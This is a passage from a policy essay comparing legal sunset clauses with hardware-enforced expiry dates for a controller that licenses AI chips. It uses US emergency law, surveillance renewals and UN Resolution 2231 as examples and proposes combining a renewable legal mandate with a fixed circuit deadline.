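The table compares legal sunsets with two chip designs. One has a fixed end date built into the circuit, and the other lets parliaments renew the controller's mandate through the public log described earlier.

| Test | Legal sunset | Chip with a fixed end date | Chip with a renewable mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for the power to continue? | Whoever the law names, such as the president or Congress | Nobody can continue it | Enough of the parliaments |
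| Can the holder renew it alone? | Yes, under the National Emergencies Act | No | Only if it controls enough of the parliaments |
| Can anyone change the date afterwards? | Yes, with a new law | Not on chips already made | Within the limits built into the chip |
| Can people dispute the end? | Yes, and both sides may act on their own view | They can dispute the evidence, but a released chip runs | The same, with the log as further evidence |
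| What survives the lapse? | Whatever the law exempts, such as open investigations | Any other lock on the chip | Any other lock on the chip |
| What does a mistaken lapse cost? | A gap until legislators act | Control of every released chip, permanently | Control of every released chip, permanently |

An end date set in firmware is closer to a legal sunset on the third test, because the chip maker can issue a later date.

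The end of a legal emergency can be disputed. The Brennan Center's list describes an emergency about Iranian oil, first declared on 15 March 1995, as having "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, but there may have been no lapse. The president issued yearly renewals on 13 January 2017 and 12 March 2018, which would leave a gap if each lasted a year from its own date. The Act instead counts from the anniversary of the declaration. The renewal notice must appear within the 90 days before that anniversary, according to a presidential message in congress.wiki's *Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2026), and both notices did.

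Either way, the emergency is still in effect. A chip's designer would have had to choose one of the two readings in advance. Under the stricter one, the chip would have blown its release fuse in January 2018, and the later notice could not have repaired it. A designer who builds a legal deadline into a circuit must settle every such ambiguity years before anyone notices it.

Law and hardware differ most in how quickly a government can restore authority that has lapsed. Congress restored section 215 of the Patriot Act within about a day in 2015, but a government that lost authority over every existing chip would need years to rebuild it through new chips.

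### Why hardware might bind better

The argument for technical expiry starts from the claim that officials tend to extend temporary powers. Experience with the National Emergencies Act supports this, but Congress let both surveillance powers lapse. The difference seems to be who decides on renewal, so a better legal rule might achieve much of what technical expiry is meant to achieve. Technical expiry would work no better than the Act if whoever controlled a chip could also sign its renewals.

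Another premise is that a legislature can always undo its own deadline, whereas nobody can restore a blown fuse. For example, the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* includes a clause under which later laws override it only if they say so explicitly. This would make it harder to pass an exception unnoticed, but it could not stop a future Congress from repealing the whole Act. A blown fuse is harder to reverse than a law, but it only constrains chips that already exist.

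Hardware expiry produces a definite result, where law may leave states arguing for years, but states can still dispute whether that result was right. If Resolution 2231 had operated through signatures on chips, Iran and its allies would still have denied that the three European states were entitled to sign. The chips would have accepted any signature made with a valid key, so the dispute would have been settled in practice in favour of whoever held the keys, and the other side would have had no way to act on its own view. The designer would have had to choose those key holders a decade earlier.

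The last premise is that a credible end date makes a power easier to accept at the start. Owners and smaller states might agree to a five-year controller if they were sure it would last only five years, but they could be sure only if their own inspectors had examined the circuits. A guaranteed expiry would also deter states that want the lasting reassurance Aarne and Petrie describe. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have kept a time limit but chose to make the treaty permanent.

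The argument therefore holds only for existing chips. A fixed date in the circuit would do more than any statute to restrain a controller that wanted to keep its power over them, but it would not restrain a government that was willing to start again with new chips.

### Why law might be safer

Flexibility matters if people need a power in an emergency after it has lapsed, as happened with the theft from Balancer's older pools. The designers of an AI controller would have to guess, years ahead, when the danger would be over, while a legislature can wait to see whether it is.

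Courts and legislatures can also change part of a power. In March 2026, the surveillance court authorised another year of collection but objected to how FBI search tools let analysts reach Americans' communications, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). The renewal the House passed in April would have added criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. A chip can check whether enough parliaments signed, but not whether they had good reasons or whether a narrower power would be enough.

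But legal safeguards need someone to enforce them. Federal law required the government to publish the March ruling, or a summary of it, by 13 September. IBTimes UK reports that by 27 October publication was 44 days late, and two senators could do little more than write a letter. The surveillance lapse also weakens the assumption that a legislature will renew a power when the country needs it, because the vote depended on an appointment.

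The choice between a fixed technical expiry and a legal sunset depends on how likely each is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a real emergency after the end date will require the power, and an 80% chance that the legislature would have kept it available. The fixed expiry then creates a 4% chance of facing an emergency without a power that the law would have provided. Suppose also a 50% chance that officials would prolong a merely legal power without good reason. If *L* is the harm of facing the emergency without the power and *A* is the harm of the unjustified extension, the fixed expiry is better when 0.5 × *A* is greater than 0.04 × *L*, which means *A* is more than 8% of *L*. If the chance of an unjustified extension is only 10%, *A* must be more than 40% of *L*.

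These probabilities are invented, and people who disagree about AI would disagree even more about the harms. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI system to kill billions of people will set *L* so high that a small chance of needing the power outweighs years of misuse. Someone who thinks a few governments could use control over computing to entrench themselves permanently may set *A* almost as high. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows that a fixed expiry looks better when the people who would otherwise renew the power are easy to capture than when they are independent and careful.

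### A legal term inside a technical limit

A designer can combine a legal sunset with technical expiry. The law could set a short, renewable term, and the circuit could enforce a later expiry date that nobody can postpone.

Suppose the chips will stop requiring licences on 1 January 2032, and until then the parliaments must renew the controller's mandate each year by law. If they refuse to renew it for 2029, the law would require the controller to sign a release message that owners could use to end the licence requirement early, and to keep signing licences until they had used it. If the controller refused, a court could order it to comply. If it defied the court, it would keep its power for at most three more years, until the licence requirement expired in 2032.

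This arrangement keeps most of the flexibility before 2032. The parliaments could narrow the mandate, attach conditions or end it, and would have to reconsider it each year. They couldn't copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty and make it permanent. The drawback is that they couldn't extend it past 2032 even for a good reason. If an emergency came the week after it expired, governments would have to rely on inspections, export controls or cutting the power to known data centres.

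The law would also have to cover several things that the chips can't prevent:

- It should forbid replacement locks on old and new chips. It could also require any exception to name the ban explicitly, as the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* does for its own rules.
- It should bar a new mandate based on substantially the same circumstances unless the parliaments approve it separately. Otherwise, a government could imitate the Russian uranium case and create the replacement before the old power ran out.
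- It should oblige the time servers to sign the date that frees the chips, with penalties for refusing or signing early.
- It should list anything that survives the end of the mandate and give each item its own end date. Section 215's exception for old investigations shows what can happen without one.
- It should provide that the power ends as soon as either the law or the chip ends it. A firmware fault that left a chip locked would then give the controller no right to keep using the lock.

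How much to rely on a legal sunset and how much on technical expiry depends on whether anyone can enforce the law against the controller. Courts can order a domestic regulator to release the chips, so the technical limit could be a backstop set far in the future. A group of powerful states may not answer to any court that all of them accept, as the argument over Resolution 2231 shows. Ending an international controller's authority would therefore have to depend more on the date in the circuit, which is a reason to set that date earlier.
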